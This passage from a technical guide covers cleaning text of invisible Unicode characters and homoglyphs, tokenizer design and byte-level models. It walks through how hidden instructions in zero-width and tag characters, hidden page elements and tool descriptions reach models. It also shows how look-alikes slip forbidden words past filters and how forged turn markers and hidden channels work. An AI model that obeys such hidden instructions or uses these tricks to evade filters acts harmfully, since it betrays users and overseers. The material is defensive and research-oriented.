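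Deletion can also create the characters it is supposed to remove. Java stores a tag character as two 16-bit halves, called surrogates. AWS shows that an attacker can place the two surrogates of one tag character on either side of a complete tag character. When a program deletes the complete character, the outer surrogates join to form a new one. The program can prevent this by also deleting unpaired surrogates and repeating the cleaning until nothing changes.

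The Java code that AWS published for this also deletes rare Chinese characters between U+2D800 and U+2DFFF, because it checks only the last 16 bits of each code point when it searches for unpaired surrogate halves. Developers who copy cleaning code should test it on normal text first.

### NFC or NFKC

Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, calculated how much hidden information look-alikes and invisible characters can carry in 40 language varieties, and how much of that capacity is left after different kinds of cleaning. They were studying watermarks, marks that show where a text came from, but the figures apply to any message hidden in this way:

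| Cleaning | Average capacity left |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Unicode's list of look-alikes | 68% |
| NFC and deletion of zero-width characters | 51% |
| Look-alikes, invisible characters, compatibility variants and unusual spaces together | Detection no better than chance |

NFKC is a poor defence against homoglyphs. It removed 96% of compatibility variants, such as full-width letters, but left 93% of look-alikes from other scripts unchanged.

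It missed the other 4% of the variants because the Python library that applied it used Unicode 14.0 data, while the study covered characters up to version 17.0. Two servers with different library versions can therefore clean the same text differently, so an audit should record the version.

NFKC loses information permanently. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizer choices affect models, notes that a model whose tokenizer applies NFKC cannot reproduce a superscript 2 from its input. Token counts give no reason to choose between NFC and NFKC, since in *MUTANT* (2025) tokens per word differed by less than 0.5% between the two in 22 Indian languages, English and program code.

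For general text, NFC is the better choice for the model's input. A filter that searches for forbidden words should check that same text, and can also check an NFKC copy, since the second check can only add matches.

### Which invisible characters can go

Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage Indic scripts and emoji. Doing so would also turn the Persian word for "bodies" into the one for "alone". In an example from Di Cristofaro, an emoji of two women kissing has eight code points, including three joiners and a variation selector. Deleting the joiners splits it into a woman, a heart, a kiss mark and another woman.

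Invisible characters are also common in clean text. Nemecek and colleagues found at least one of their four zero-width characters in ordinary text from 22 of the 40 language varieties, although only Khmer had enough of them to interfere with a watermark.

A workable rule looks at where each character stands:

| Characters | Rule | What deleting all of them would damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Keep only in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales | These flags, which become plain black flags |
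| Zero-width space | Keep only in scripts without visible spaces between words | Line breaks in Khmer and Thai |
| Joiner and non-joiner | Keep one at a time, in listed emoji or between letters of scripts that need them | Persian words, Indic consonant forms, combined emoji |
| Variation selectors | Keep only in combinations that Unicode lists | Emoji style, some Mongolian and Chinese characters |
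| Direction controls | Keep complete pairs in right-to-left text | Layout of Arabic or Hebrew mixed with English |
| Control characters | Keep tabs and line breaks | Paragraphs, tables, program code |

This rule leaves a small channel open. A non-joiner has no visible effect after a Persian letter that never connects to the next letter, so a writer could hide one bit there by including or omitting it. But the zero-width version of "Reply VIOLET" needs 96 invisible characters, and the rule would not allow them in a row.

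### A short list of look-alikes or the full one

Unicode's security standard, UTS #39, lists characters that people may confuse, mainly so that software can catch imitations of domain names and other identifiers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compares this list with a table of only 47 pairs, almost all of which match a Cyrillic or Greek letter with a Latin one it resembles.

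Shill and Nandi studied detectors, programs that classify a text as written by a person or an AI. Earlier tests had usually altered only the AI-written texts, but Shill and Nandi altered the human texts in the same way. They tested nine detectors on two collections of English texts, RAID and DetectRL, and set each detector to misclassify about 1% of unaltered human texts as AI-written.

Zero-width characters caused the worst errors. One detector measures how predictable a text is to a small language model, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable. With zero-width characters inserted, it flagged 98.5% of the human-written texts in RAID as AI-written, probably because long runs of the same invisible character are easy to predict. An older kind of test, which alters only the AI texts, would have missed this. Under that test, the detector's chance of ranking an AI text above a human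 one rose from 75% to almost 100%, but it fell to 58% when both kinds of text were altered.

The cleaning program deleted the zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using the short table, and applied NFKC. It exactly restored 97% of the documents containing zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original. The detector's false positives fell to 1.0%, and all nine detectors returned to their normal performance.

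Look-alikes were harder to undo:

| Collection | Table | Substitutions reversed | Unaltered documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | Full list, 1,861 entries | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full list, 1,861 entries | 98.0% | 2.0% |

On RAID, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more unaltered human-written texts as machine-generated with the full list, and none did with the short table. The full list reversed only slightly more substitutions than the short table on that dataset. Its large advantage, 98.0% against 61.8%, comes from DetectRL, so it should not be treated as the benefit gained in exchange for the false positives on RAID.

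The comparison also seems to mix two changes, replacing letters and collapsing repeated spaces. With the full list, the detectors recovered from an attack that adds extra spaces. Replacing letters cannot explain that, so the full-list version must have collapsed repeated spaces as well. When Shill and Nandi added this step to the short table, one detector flagged more people. The full list therefore still looks worse, but the difference is four detectors that flagged more people against one, rather than four against none.

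The full list does damage partly because it maps many characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital I becomes a lowercase l. The short table has gaps. It lacks the Cyrillic capital "І", which is one reason only 31% of the homoglyph documents in RAID came back exactly, although they were almost identical to the originals. An attacker who knows the table can use a letter it lacks.

Both tables suit English better than other languages. The short table would change two of the three letters in the Russian word "она" ("she"), leaving a mix of Latin and Cyrillic. A program can avoid this by replacing look-alikes only in words that also contain Latin letters, but it would then miss "рау", which is written entirely in Cyrillic and looks like "pay". For multilingual text, it is safer to leave the letters unchanged in the model's copy and use the full list only in a separate copy for the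 filter.

One attack in the study replaced about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms, and the cleaning program restored none of those documents.

### Cleaning helps at use but can harm training

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained a detector of AI-written text and varied whether they cleaned the training texts, the texts it later judged, or both. With false accusations held at 1%, their main model found these shares of the AI-written texts in RAID:

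| Training texts | Judged without cleaning | Judged after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 79.48% | 94.52% |
| Left as they were | 93.78% | 96.57% |

RAID contains each text in many altered versions. Cleaning turned some of these back into exact copies of the original, which the preparation program then deleted. In a sample of 1,892 rows, this left 1,223 distinct texts, a loss of 35.4%. The detector trained on cleaned text therefore had fewer training examples, and none contained look-alike characters, zero-width spaces or extra spaces. Some still contained other alterations, such as paraphrases.

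Most of the harm appears when that detector is run on uncleaned text. It found only 11.05% of the AI texts with look-alike characters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces, while the detector trained on the original data found 85.78% and 73.80%. After cleaning, this second detector found 96.98% of both, the same as for unaltered text.

If the application always cleans its input, the way the training data was prepared matters less. The right-hand column shows a difference of about 2 points, while three training runs of one version with different random starting values differed by up to 10.68 points. The developer of a chat model may have a reason to clean the training data, since a model that never saw tag characters may not learn to read hidden text, though Mady and colleagues did not test this.

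Their cleaning program is also unsuitable for many languages because it removes all combining marks. This turns é into e, and in Hindi it would delete several vowel signs and the sign that joins consonants.

### Injection before and after cleaning

Restoring a detector's accuracy does not show that a chat model will resist hidden instructions. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested that directly. They made 6,200 web pages in the style of social media and planted instructions in five ways. A search program chose pages for each question, and an open language model answered from them under a standing order not to follow instructions in the pages. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction anyway:

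| Where the instruction was | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Average of all five | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Unicode cleaning here meant applying NFKC and deleting control characters. It stopped two thirds of the zero-width attacks but hardly any of the others, because the instructions in those were written in ordinary letters. In the last column, the model also had to cite a passage for every sentence.

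On pages without attacks, HTML and Unicode cleaning together did little harm. The usual score for how high the right page ranks in the search results fell from 0.462 to 0.450 (1 means the right page always comes first), and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about 2 percentage points. Guo and Wei do not report these drops for Unicode cleaning alone, but they do report that it added less than 0.5% to the response time.

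Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more often on real web pages, with the average success rate rising from 19.1% to 22.2% with Unicode cleaning and from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence.

In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) compared two cleaning programs on Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one option from a list. They wrote one program after looking at only a few kinds of attack, including zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes. They wrote the other with all the planned attacks in mind, including soft hyphens, joiners, variation selectors and full-width letters.

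A further-trained version of Laya lost an average of 34.9% of its right answers to character tricks that the narrow program deliberately left out. The narrow program reduced that loss to 23.7%, and the broad one reduced it to 1.5%. With either program, the share of right answers on unaltered texts stayed at 87.1%. A developer whose rule lists only the characters from known attacks should expect a result closer to the narrow program's.

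These figures measure wrong answers rather than obeyed instructions. Adding a message in tag characters made only 2.8% of Laya's right answers wrong. Instructions in visible sentences succeeded 36.8% of the time without cleaning and 15.5% of the time with the broad program. That program also deletes suspicious sentences, so the drop can't be attributed to its Unicode rules.

Neither study measured how much Unicode cleaning alone degrades a chat model's or coding agent's ordinary work across several languages, and no such measurement appears to have been published as of December 2026. The evidence supports deleting invisible characters from input, but developers still need to measure the effect on their own systems.

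### Source code and files

A cleaning rule made for prose can break a program. Collapsing repeated spaces destroys the indentation that Python uses to group lines. NFKC can change the text inside quotation marks, and therefore what the program prints or compares. Cleaning a file that contains the 47-pair table written out as letters would make the table replace every letter with itself.

Coding agents have a further problem because they edit the files they read. If an agent reads a cleaned copy, it may try to replace a line that does not exist in that form in the real file. If it writes the whole cleaned copy back, it also changes lines outside the requested edit.

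Leaving code uncleaned is also risky. Of the attacks that still worked after Guo and Wei's defences, 31% used zero-width or look-alike characters inside code. Guo and Wei's cleaning could miss characters in text marked as a code block, and an attacker can mark any text that way.

For code, showing invisible characters is therefore better than deleting them. The application can replace each run of them with a visible note in the model's copy and keep the original file for editing. It can also refuse files with direction controls until a person has looked at them, since the controls can disguise what the code does.

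### Cleaning every route into the model

The filter has to check the same cleaned text that the model receives. Cleaning only the filter's copy leaves any hidden instruction in the model's input, while cleaning only the model's copy can restore a forbidden word that the filter has already missed. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing whether the safety system and the main model handle zero-width characters, direction controls and look-alike characters in the same way.

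Besides user messages, a model's input can include web pages, files, e-mails, search results, other models' answers and tool descriptions, all of which need cleaning. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. It tests eight techniques for planting instructions in the tools' descriptions, names or input formats. The instructions reached the model with all eight, and a cleaning program that searched for suspicious wording missed four, including a description written in tag characters.

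A program has to decode a file before removing invisible characters, because these characters are often stored in coded form. A web page can contain a zero-width space as "&amp;#8203;", and a data file can contain it as "\u200b". If the program cleans the file first, it finds only ordinary letters, digits and punctuation, and the invisible character appears when the file is decoded.

Normalization also has to come before the check for special tokens. If the check runs first, it will miss an assistant-turn marker typed with full-width brackets, and NFKC will then turn those brackets into ordinary ones, completing the marker. The application should normalize each piece of untrusted text, encode it as ordinary characters, and only then add its own markers. Normalizing the finished prompt could damage the genuine markers, because some models use full-width characters in them.

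### Inside the tokenizer or before it

A developer who trains a new model can build the cleaning into the tokenizer. Graves calls this the most robust defence, because the model never receives the hidden text. It covers every application and input route, including those that another developer would forget.

NFC in the tokenizer may also help the model learn. *TokSuite* points out that without normalization, the vocabulary can contain two tokens for é that look the same. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models whose tokenizers differed in a single setting. In all three pairs that tested NFC, the model with NFC had a lower average prediction error over 31 languages, and in two of them the difference was larger than the usual variation between training runs. The experiment did not measure security or the effect of deleting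 characters.

The main objection is that the tokenizer would apply one rule to everything. A public chatbot can do without most invisible characters, but a code editor has to return them exactly. If the tokenizer discards them, no product built on the model can reproduce them reliably from its input. The rule is also hard to change after training, while attackers can switch characters in a day. And a separate filter still processes the original text unless its developer applies exactly the same rule.

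It is better to clean the text before it reaches the tokenizer, and to use a tokenizer that preserves every character or changes only what NFC changes. Each developer then has to remember to clean the text, but a provider can fix this by cleaning it in its API by default and letting customers switch the cleaning off for code. This keeps most of the robustness, and the provider can update the cleaning rule without retraining the model.

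### A test plan

The attack set should contain harmless instructions hidden in tag characters, zero-width characters and variation selectors, as well as forbidden words broken up by invisible characters or look-alikes. Someone who didn't write the cleaning rule should write part of the set, because Khan and P found a large difference between expected and unexpected characters. For other languages, the auditor can use the zero-width attack from *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual test of AI-text detectors. The attack inserts four characters, including both joiners, so a rule that deletes every joiner would remove the attack from a Persian text but also damage the spelling.

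For clean text, the auditor can start with FLORES+, which Nemecek and colleagues used. It has the same 1,012 sentences in each of the 40 language varieties they studied. It covers only one style of writing, so the auditor should add chat messages with emoji, mathematical notation, and names in several scripts. The code set should include programs with their own tests, and files that legitimately contain non-English text or invisible characters.

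| Set | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Each attack with and without cleaning | Share of instructions obeyed and of forbidden words missed, for each type of character |
| Clean multilingual text | The same questions with and without cleaning | Share of texts changed in each language; answers that became wrong or right |
| Code | Each program's own tests, and small edits by the agent | Files changed, tests broken, edits that failed |
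| All three | The cleaning a second time | Texts that change again, which should be zero; added response time |

Results for each language are necessary because an average can hide damage to one language. If the rule changes 5% of the Persian sentences and none in the other 39 varieties, the average across all 40 is only 0.125%.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, offers two measures of whether a text survives encoding and decoding, and both also work for cleaning. One is the share of texts that come back exactly. The other is the character error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters divided by the length of the original. According to *TokEval*, if many texts come back changed but the error rate is near zero, the changes are probably minor and systematic. Such changes can still matter in Persian. Removing one non-joiner from a 100-character sentence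 gives an error rate of only 1% but may turn "bodies" into "alone". Someone who reads the language should look at a sample of the changed sentences.

The number of attacks tested limits how low a success rate the test can establish. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 30 attacks, it could be almost 10%.

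## Choosing a different tokenizer, or none

Cleaning the input removes many hidden characters, but it cannot repair an under-trained token or stop one string from having several token sequences, because those problems come from the vocabulary. A developer who has not yet trained a model can choose a tokenizer that avoids some of them, or let the model read bytes directly. Either choice also affects how well the model works and how much computation it needs to process a page of text.

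### Fourteen models, fourteen tokenizers

Published models differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them reveals little about the effects of their tokenizers. *TokSuite* (first released in December 2025) avoids this problem by using 14 models with the same architecture, sequence of training documents and number of training steps. Each has about one billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, and uses a different existing tokenizer. A token that occurs in several vocabularies starts training with the same vector in each of those models.

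The models still differed in how much text they were trained on. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to 452 GB of text with Llama 3.2's tokenizer but only 100 GB with ByT5's, which uses one token per byte. The researchers retrained four of the models on identical text and found about the same robustness as before, but ByT5 was not among them.

The test starts from 40 easy questions, such as the capital of France, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, plus some in mathematics and science. Native speakers altered them in ways that change the tokens but hardly affect a human reader, including typos, missing accents, homoglyphs, zero-width characters and decorative Unicode letters. This produced almost 5,000 test items. The measure is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

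drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

A model that falls from 90% to 72% therefore has a drop of 0.20. These are the results for nine of the tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Tokens per English word | Clean accuracy | Drop: homoglyphs, English | Drop: zero-width, Farsi | Drop: Unicode styling | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 1.75 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
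| ByT5 (bytes) | 4.40 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

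With 40 questions per language, a single question moves a drop by about 0.03, so small differences within a column mean little.

TokenMonster has the lowest average drop, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and was built only from English text. The researchers suspect this is because it is more consistent. It treats "hello" as the same word with or without a leading space, while many tokenizers have a separate entry for each.

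XGLM did well because its tokenizer applies NFKC, which turns most decorative letters back into ordinary ones before the model receives them. Without the styling column, XGLM's average drop would be 0.23, the same as Llama 3.2's and slightly worse than the average of all 14. XGLM did worst of all on styles that NFKC cannot undo, such as upside-down letters. The mBERT tokenizer also cleans its input by removing or replacing zero-width characters, which probably explains mBERT's small drop in Farsi.

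### How much of the difference is the tokenizer?

A model can have a low drop without answering more altered questions correctly, because the drop is relative to its clean accuracy. TokenMonster and ByT5 have the lowest clean accuracies. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by the share it keeps gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on altered questions, which is 0.63 for TokenMonster and 0.62 for ByT5, against 0.64 for Llama 3.2 and 0.67 for XGLM. By this estimate, the robust tokenizers brought no advantage in absolute terms. ByT5 might have done better if it had been trained on as much text as the others.

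*TokSuite* concludes that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or training. Its figures only partly support this. Among three models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion. But for English typos and similar noise, the drop shrank from 0.20 in the smallest model to 0.09 in the largest.

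Published models with far more training also did better. Qwen3-8B-Base had an average drop of 0.11, while the small model with the same tokenizer had 0.26. That 0.15 gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 14 tokenizers. The tokenizer cannot be the cause, but the two models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison does not show which of those helped.

The clearest drawback of the byte-level design is that it splits text into more tokens. ByT5 uses 4.40 tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word, while Llama 3.2 uses 1.26 and 1.94. A 4,096-token window therefore holds about 930 English words for ByT5 and 3,250 for Llama 3.2.

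### Why one wrong letter disturbs several tokens

Tao, Friedland and Kong measured how far typing errors spread through the token sequence in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (August 2026). In the five-rule tokenizer, replacing the f in "café" with an x turns one token into three (ca, x and é), which takes one replacement and two insertions, while deleting the whole word removes only one token.

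Across five real tokenizers, replacing 10% of the characters at random changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as deleting 10% of the words. The ratio fell towards 4 at higher rates. A text has several times as many characters as words, so the same rate means more character edits than word edits. The gap per edit is smaller, with each replaced character changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and each deleted word changing 1.0 to 1.7.

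A model that reads single characters avoids the re-splitting. Tao and colleagues trained one such model, CANINE, and three models with ordinary tokenizers to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its normal score, while the others kept 49 to 55%. With 10% of the words missing, all four kept 85 to 90% of their normal scores.

Token changes do not fully explain how much an edit shifts a model's representation of a sentence, because removing a word also removes its meaning. For the same amount of token change, a word edit shifted the representation about three times as much as a character edit. The study used random errors in English text, so its figures do not predict the effect of a homoglyph or zero-width space placed by an attacker.

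### How a model can read bytes without becoming too slow

Running a large model once per byte is expensive. Most byte-level models therefore group the bytes before the main computation, as *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* notes. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a model from Meta, BLT for short, that does this in five steps:

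1. Each byte selects one of 256 vectors. The model adds vectors for the last three to eight bytes together, which it looks up in tables of fixed size.
2. A separate, small language model estimates how uncertain each next byte is. Where the uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, a new group begins. These groups are called patches.
3. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector.
4. The large model, which does most of the work, runs once per patch.
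5. A small decoder turns the result back into bytes, one at a time.

The uncertainty in step 2 is the entropy of the next byte. If eight bytes are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one byte has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, the entropy is 0.29 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the first case would start a new patch and the second would not. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once the model has written "M", the rest of "Mozart" is easy to predict and can stay in one patch.

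Unlike tokens, patches have no numbers and don't come from a fixed list, and developers can make them longer without enlarging a vocabulary. Llama 3's tokens average 4.4 bytes, while BLT can use patches of 6 or 8 bytes, so its large model runs less often.

### Byte models against BPE models

Pagnoni and colleagues report that BLT matched Llama 3 when both were trained with the same amount of computation, at sizes up to eight billion parameters and on up to four trillion bytes of text. BLT could also answer with as little as half the computation if the developer accepted slightly lower scores.

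Later comparisons are less favourable to bytes. *Byte Language Models* (October 2026) compares a byte model with one that has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The byte model predicted text better when both had the same number of parameters, but the token model did better when both used the same amount of training computation. Bytes might therefore suit a developer limited by memory better than one limited by training budget.

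*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) suggests that the disadvantage shrinks with scale. Byte models that write text from left to right started behind BPE models but had nearly caught up at about 10²² arithmetic operations, a modest amount of computation for today's leading models. Byte models that instead fill in masked text in any order stayed far behind their BPE counterparts, even with as many parameters.

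*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (November 2026) compares a byte model and a BPE model, each with about 350 million parameters, trained on the same text in the same order with the same method. The byte model uses patches of fixed length, a simpler design than BLT's. It did better on a test of character manipulation, the BPE model did better on a test of factual recall and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and the two tied on the remaining tasks.

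That study also shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. On program code, the BPE model needed 0.600 bits to predict each byte when both models were given matching stretches of text. When it was tested on stretches longer than those it was trained on, the figure rose to 0.843, and the byte model appeared better.

Grouping bytes can also make a model less robust than a plain byte model. In *TokSuite*'s tests of published models, BLT-1B had the same average drop as Llama-3.2-1B, 0.21, although Pagnoni and colleagues say that BLT handles noisy input better than models with tokenizers. BLT-1B did slightly better than Llama on English noise and worse on noise in other languages. Bolmo-1B, another byte model that groups its input, lost more on English noise than any of the 14 models in the controlled comparison. The grouping depends on patterns in the training data, so it may fail on unusual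 text for the same reason a tokenizer does. Alqahtani and colleagues argue that byte-level models move the design problem elsewhere instead of removing it.

### Which hidden channels a byte model closes

A string has exactly one byte sequence, so two of the earlier checks are unnecessary for a byte model. But the model still receives every invisible character, because those characters are also made of bytes.

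| Problem | In a byte-level model |
|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens of several bytes | Gone, because there are no such tokens |
| Several token sequences for one string | Gone; the text determines the bytes |
| Tag characters, zero-width characters, variation selectors | Still reach the model exactly |
| Homoglyphs | Still have different bytes |
| Forged special tokens | Still possible if the model uses special tokens and the application encodes them carelessly |
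| Messages hidden in the choice of words | Still possible, and easier to receive |

The last row follows from the second. A byte model has no segmentation ambiguity, so the receiver can read the sender's units directly from the text.

Hidden text in tag characters may also be easier for a plain byte model to read, because the model always receives each hidden letter's four bytes separately. A BPE tokenizer can merge some of those bytes, which disturbs their regular pattern. Whether a byte model is therefore more likely to follow hidden instructions is an open question. An auditor can test this with the same trivia questions used for any other model.

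BLT's tables for runs of three to eight bytes could bring back under-training, since some rows may be used only for rare runs. The effect should be milder than with a glitch token because the model also receives a vector for each byte.

For these reasons, a byte-level model needs the same text cleaning as any other model, but its developer can skip the search for under-trained multi-byte tokens and the comparison of token splits.

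### Why models can write bytes that are not text

In UTF-8, the first byte of a character determines how many bytes must follow. The byte C3 starts a two-byte character, so the next byte must be between 80 and BF, such as the A9 in é. A model that picks bytes one at a time can produce invalid text by writing a space after C3 or by stopping there.

*UTF-8 Plumbing* proves that this is possible for any vocabulary with at least one entry that is not valid UTF-8 by itself, because the model can output that entry alone. The problem therefore affects ordinary tokenizers too, including the byte-level BPE of Llama 3 and Qwen3 and the byte fallback of Gemma and Mistral.

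An application can display a correct answer incorrectly if it decodes each token as it arrives. For example, a tokenizer may split the mathematical symbol ∀ into one token for the bytes E2 88 and another for 80, and decoding them separately produces two errors instead of the symbol. Several widely used programs for running models had this fault, and their developers fixed it by holding back the text until the character is complete.

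Another fault appeared in SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar. The old version checked whole characters and crashed in all 100 tests that required the model to write an emoji. The new version checks bytes and crashed in none of those tests, although the model chose the right emoji in only 62.

Invalid output matters to an auditor because different byte sequences can look the same in a text log once a program replaces the broken bytes with U+FFFD. Skipping the broken bytes is riskier. If a model writes a forbidden word with a stray C3 byte in the middle, a filter that compares bytes may miss it, and a program that skips the C3 will then display the intact word. The log should therefore keep the original bytes or token IDs, and the filter should check the text as the user will receive it.

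A developer can also prevent invalid output by allowing only bytes that continue a valid character. After the byte C3, for example, the program would set the probability of every byte outside the range 80–BF to zero and prevent the model from ending its answer there.

### Options between BPE and bytes

Switching from BPE to a Unigram tokenizer should avoid one source of under-trained tokens, because Unigram does not need to keep merge fragments such as "fé" in its vocabulary. One string can still be split in many ways, and invisible characters still get through unless a separate cleaning step removes them.

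There is little evidence that Unigram makes models more robust to altered text. Of the 14 tokenizers, only XGLM's clearly uses Unigram, and its advantage comes from NFKC. (Gemma 2's developers describe its tokenizer as Unigram, but the version in Hugging Face's library is BPE.) XGLM's accuracy on unaltered text (0.86) and its 1.23 tokens per English word are close to Llama 3.2's, so Unigram need not lower accuracy or produce many more tokens. But XGLM's tokenizer reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, which makes it unsuitable for program code.

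Developers can also remove most of a BPE tokenizer's vocabulary. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), models trained with 75% or 90% of the vocabulary blocked predicted text slightly better than the full-vocabulary model at the largest training budget. The average token shrank from 4.57 bytes to 4.16 with 75% blocked and 3.71 with 90% blocked, so the same text takes about 10% or 23% more tokens. A smaller vocabulary should have fewer rare tokens that go untrained, but the comparison didn't test for glitch tokens. Text can still be split into tokens in more than one way, and it can still contain invisible characters.

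**Training on varied splits.** BPE dropout makes the tokenizer skip some merges at random during training. The model would then see "café" sometimes as one token and sometimes as ca, f and é. This should make it less dependent on the canonical split and give it more practice with small pieces. *TokSuite* recommends studying the idea but does not test it.

The closest measurement comes from Tao and colleagues, who trained models on text with random errors, which change the characters as well as how the tokenizer splits them. After this training, one sentence-comparison model kept 59% of its score with 10% of the characters replaced, up from 52%, but scored slightly lower on clean text. In chat-type models, the gap between the predictions for clean and damaged text fell from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

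Training on varied splits could also widen a hidden channel. A model trained to write unusual splits may produce them more often, so its choice of split could carry more information. To limit this, the developer could vary only the splits of the input, or combine the training with canonical generation.

**Sampling byte by byte from an existing model.** *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ByteSampler, a method that converts a trained BPE model into one that predicts bytes, without retraining it. This solves a problem that occurs when a user's text ends in the middle of a token. After "Hello wor", the small model OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of only 0.05%, because in training it almost always saw " world" as a single token.

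ByteSampler considers every canonical token sequence that begins with the user's text and adds up the probabilities for each possible next byte. Suppose that a text ends in "ca" and the five-rule tokenizer allows two ways to continue:

- The token "café" has 30% of the probability, and its next byte is f.
- The token "ca" has the other 70%. After it, the model would write f 40% of the time and n 60% of the time.

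The next byte is therefore f with probability 30% + 70% × 40% = 58%. Ordinary sampling would commit to the token "ca" and give f a probability of 40%.

With OLMo2-1B, this raised the share of correctly predicted next characters in English from 29% to 82%. The model needed 0.87 bits to predict each character, almost the same as the 0.85 it needed with tokens. Repairing only the end of the user's text takes less than one extra token on average. Writing a whole answer byte by byte is much slower, because the model runs about once per byte instead of once per token, and an English token in this test averaged 4.5 characters.

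Like canonical generation, ByteSampler removes the model's freedom to choose among splits. The model still reads its input as BPE tokens, so under-trained tokens, homoglyphs and invisible characters affect it as before. ByteSampler also does not work with Unigram tokenizers.

An earlier conversion method did more harm in *TokSuite*. It reduced the average drop of the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer from 0.26 to 0.17, but also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 0.86 to 0.65. By the same rough multiplication as before, the converted model would answer 54% of altered questions correctly, down from 64%. Developers should therefore check clean accuracy before relying on such a conversion.

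**Reading an image of the text.** If an application renders the text as an image and gives the model only that image, the model receives roughly what a person would see. Tag characters and zero-width spaces disappear if the rendering software draws nothing for them. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin one, so homoglyphs no longer break up words.

The last point is also a weakness. A model that receives only an image of the text cannot tell a genuine web address from an imitation with one Cyrillic letter, and it may confuse a lowercase l with a 1 in a password or a line of code. Very small or faint text can still carry instructions that people overlook. The model still answers in tokens, so the checks on its output remain necessary.

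None of the robustness studies above included image input, so a developer would have to measure the loss in accuracy and the extra computing time. For most applications, it is safer to compare the picture with the extracted text and give the model the cleaned characters.

### When a provider changes the tokenizer

Developers sometimes change tokenizers between model releases. Meta switched from byte fallback to byte-level BPE between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Microsoft's Phi-3 used a different type of tokenizer from the Phi models before and after it, according to *UTF-8 Plumbing*. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which changed the number of tokens for the same text and therefore the cost. If a prompt grows from 1,000 to 1,200 tokens at the same price per token, it costs 20% more, and a fixed context window holds less text.

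After changing the tokenizer, a developer has to repeat most of the audit, because the list of what happens to each invisible character, the list of under-trained tokens and the rate of non-canonical outputs are all specific to one vocabulary. The developer also has to switch off any GlitchPatch table until a new one is ready. Stored token IDs remain useful only if the log includes the tokenizer version.

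Guard models also need retesting, even if they keep their old tokenizer, because researchers have found that their weaknesses vary by tokenizer type.

Customers who cannot inspect the tokenizer can watch for changes by sending the same short list of strings every day, including accented words, emoji, program code and invisible characters, and recording how many input tokens the provider reports. If the counts change, the tokenizer or a step before it has probably changed. Constant counts are weaker evidence that nothing changed, because different ways of splitting a string can produce the same number of tokens.
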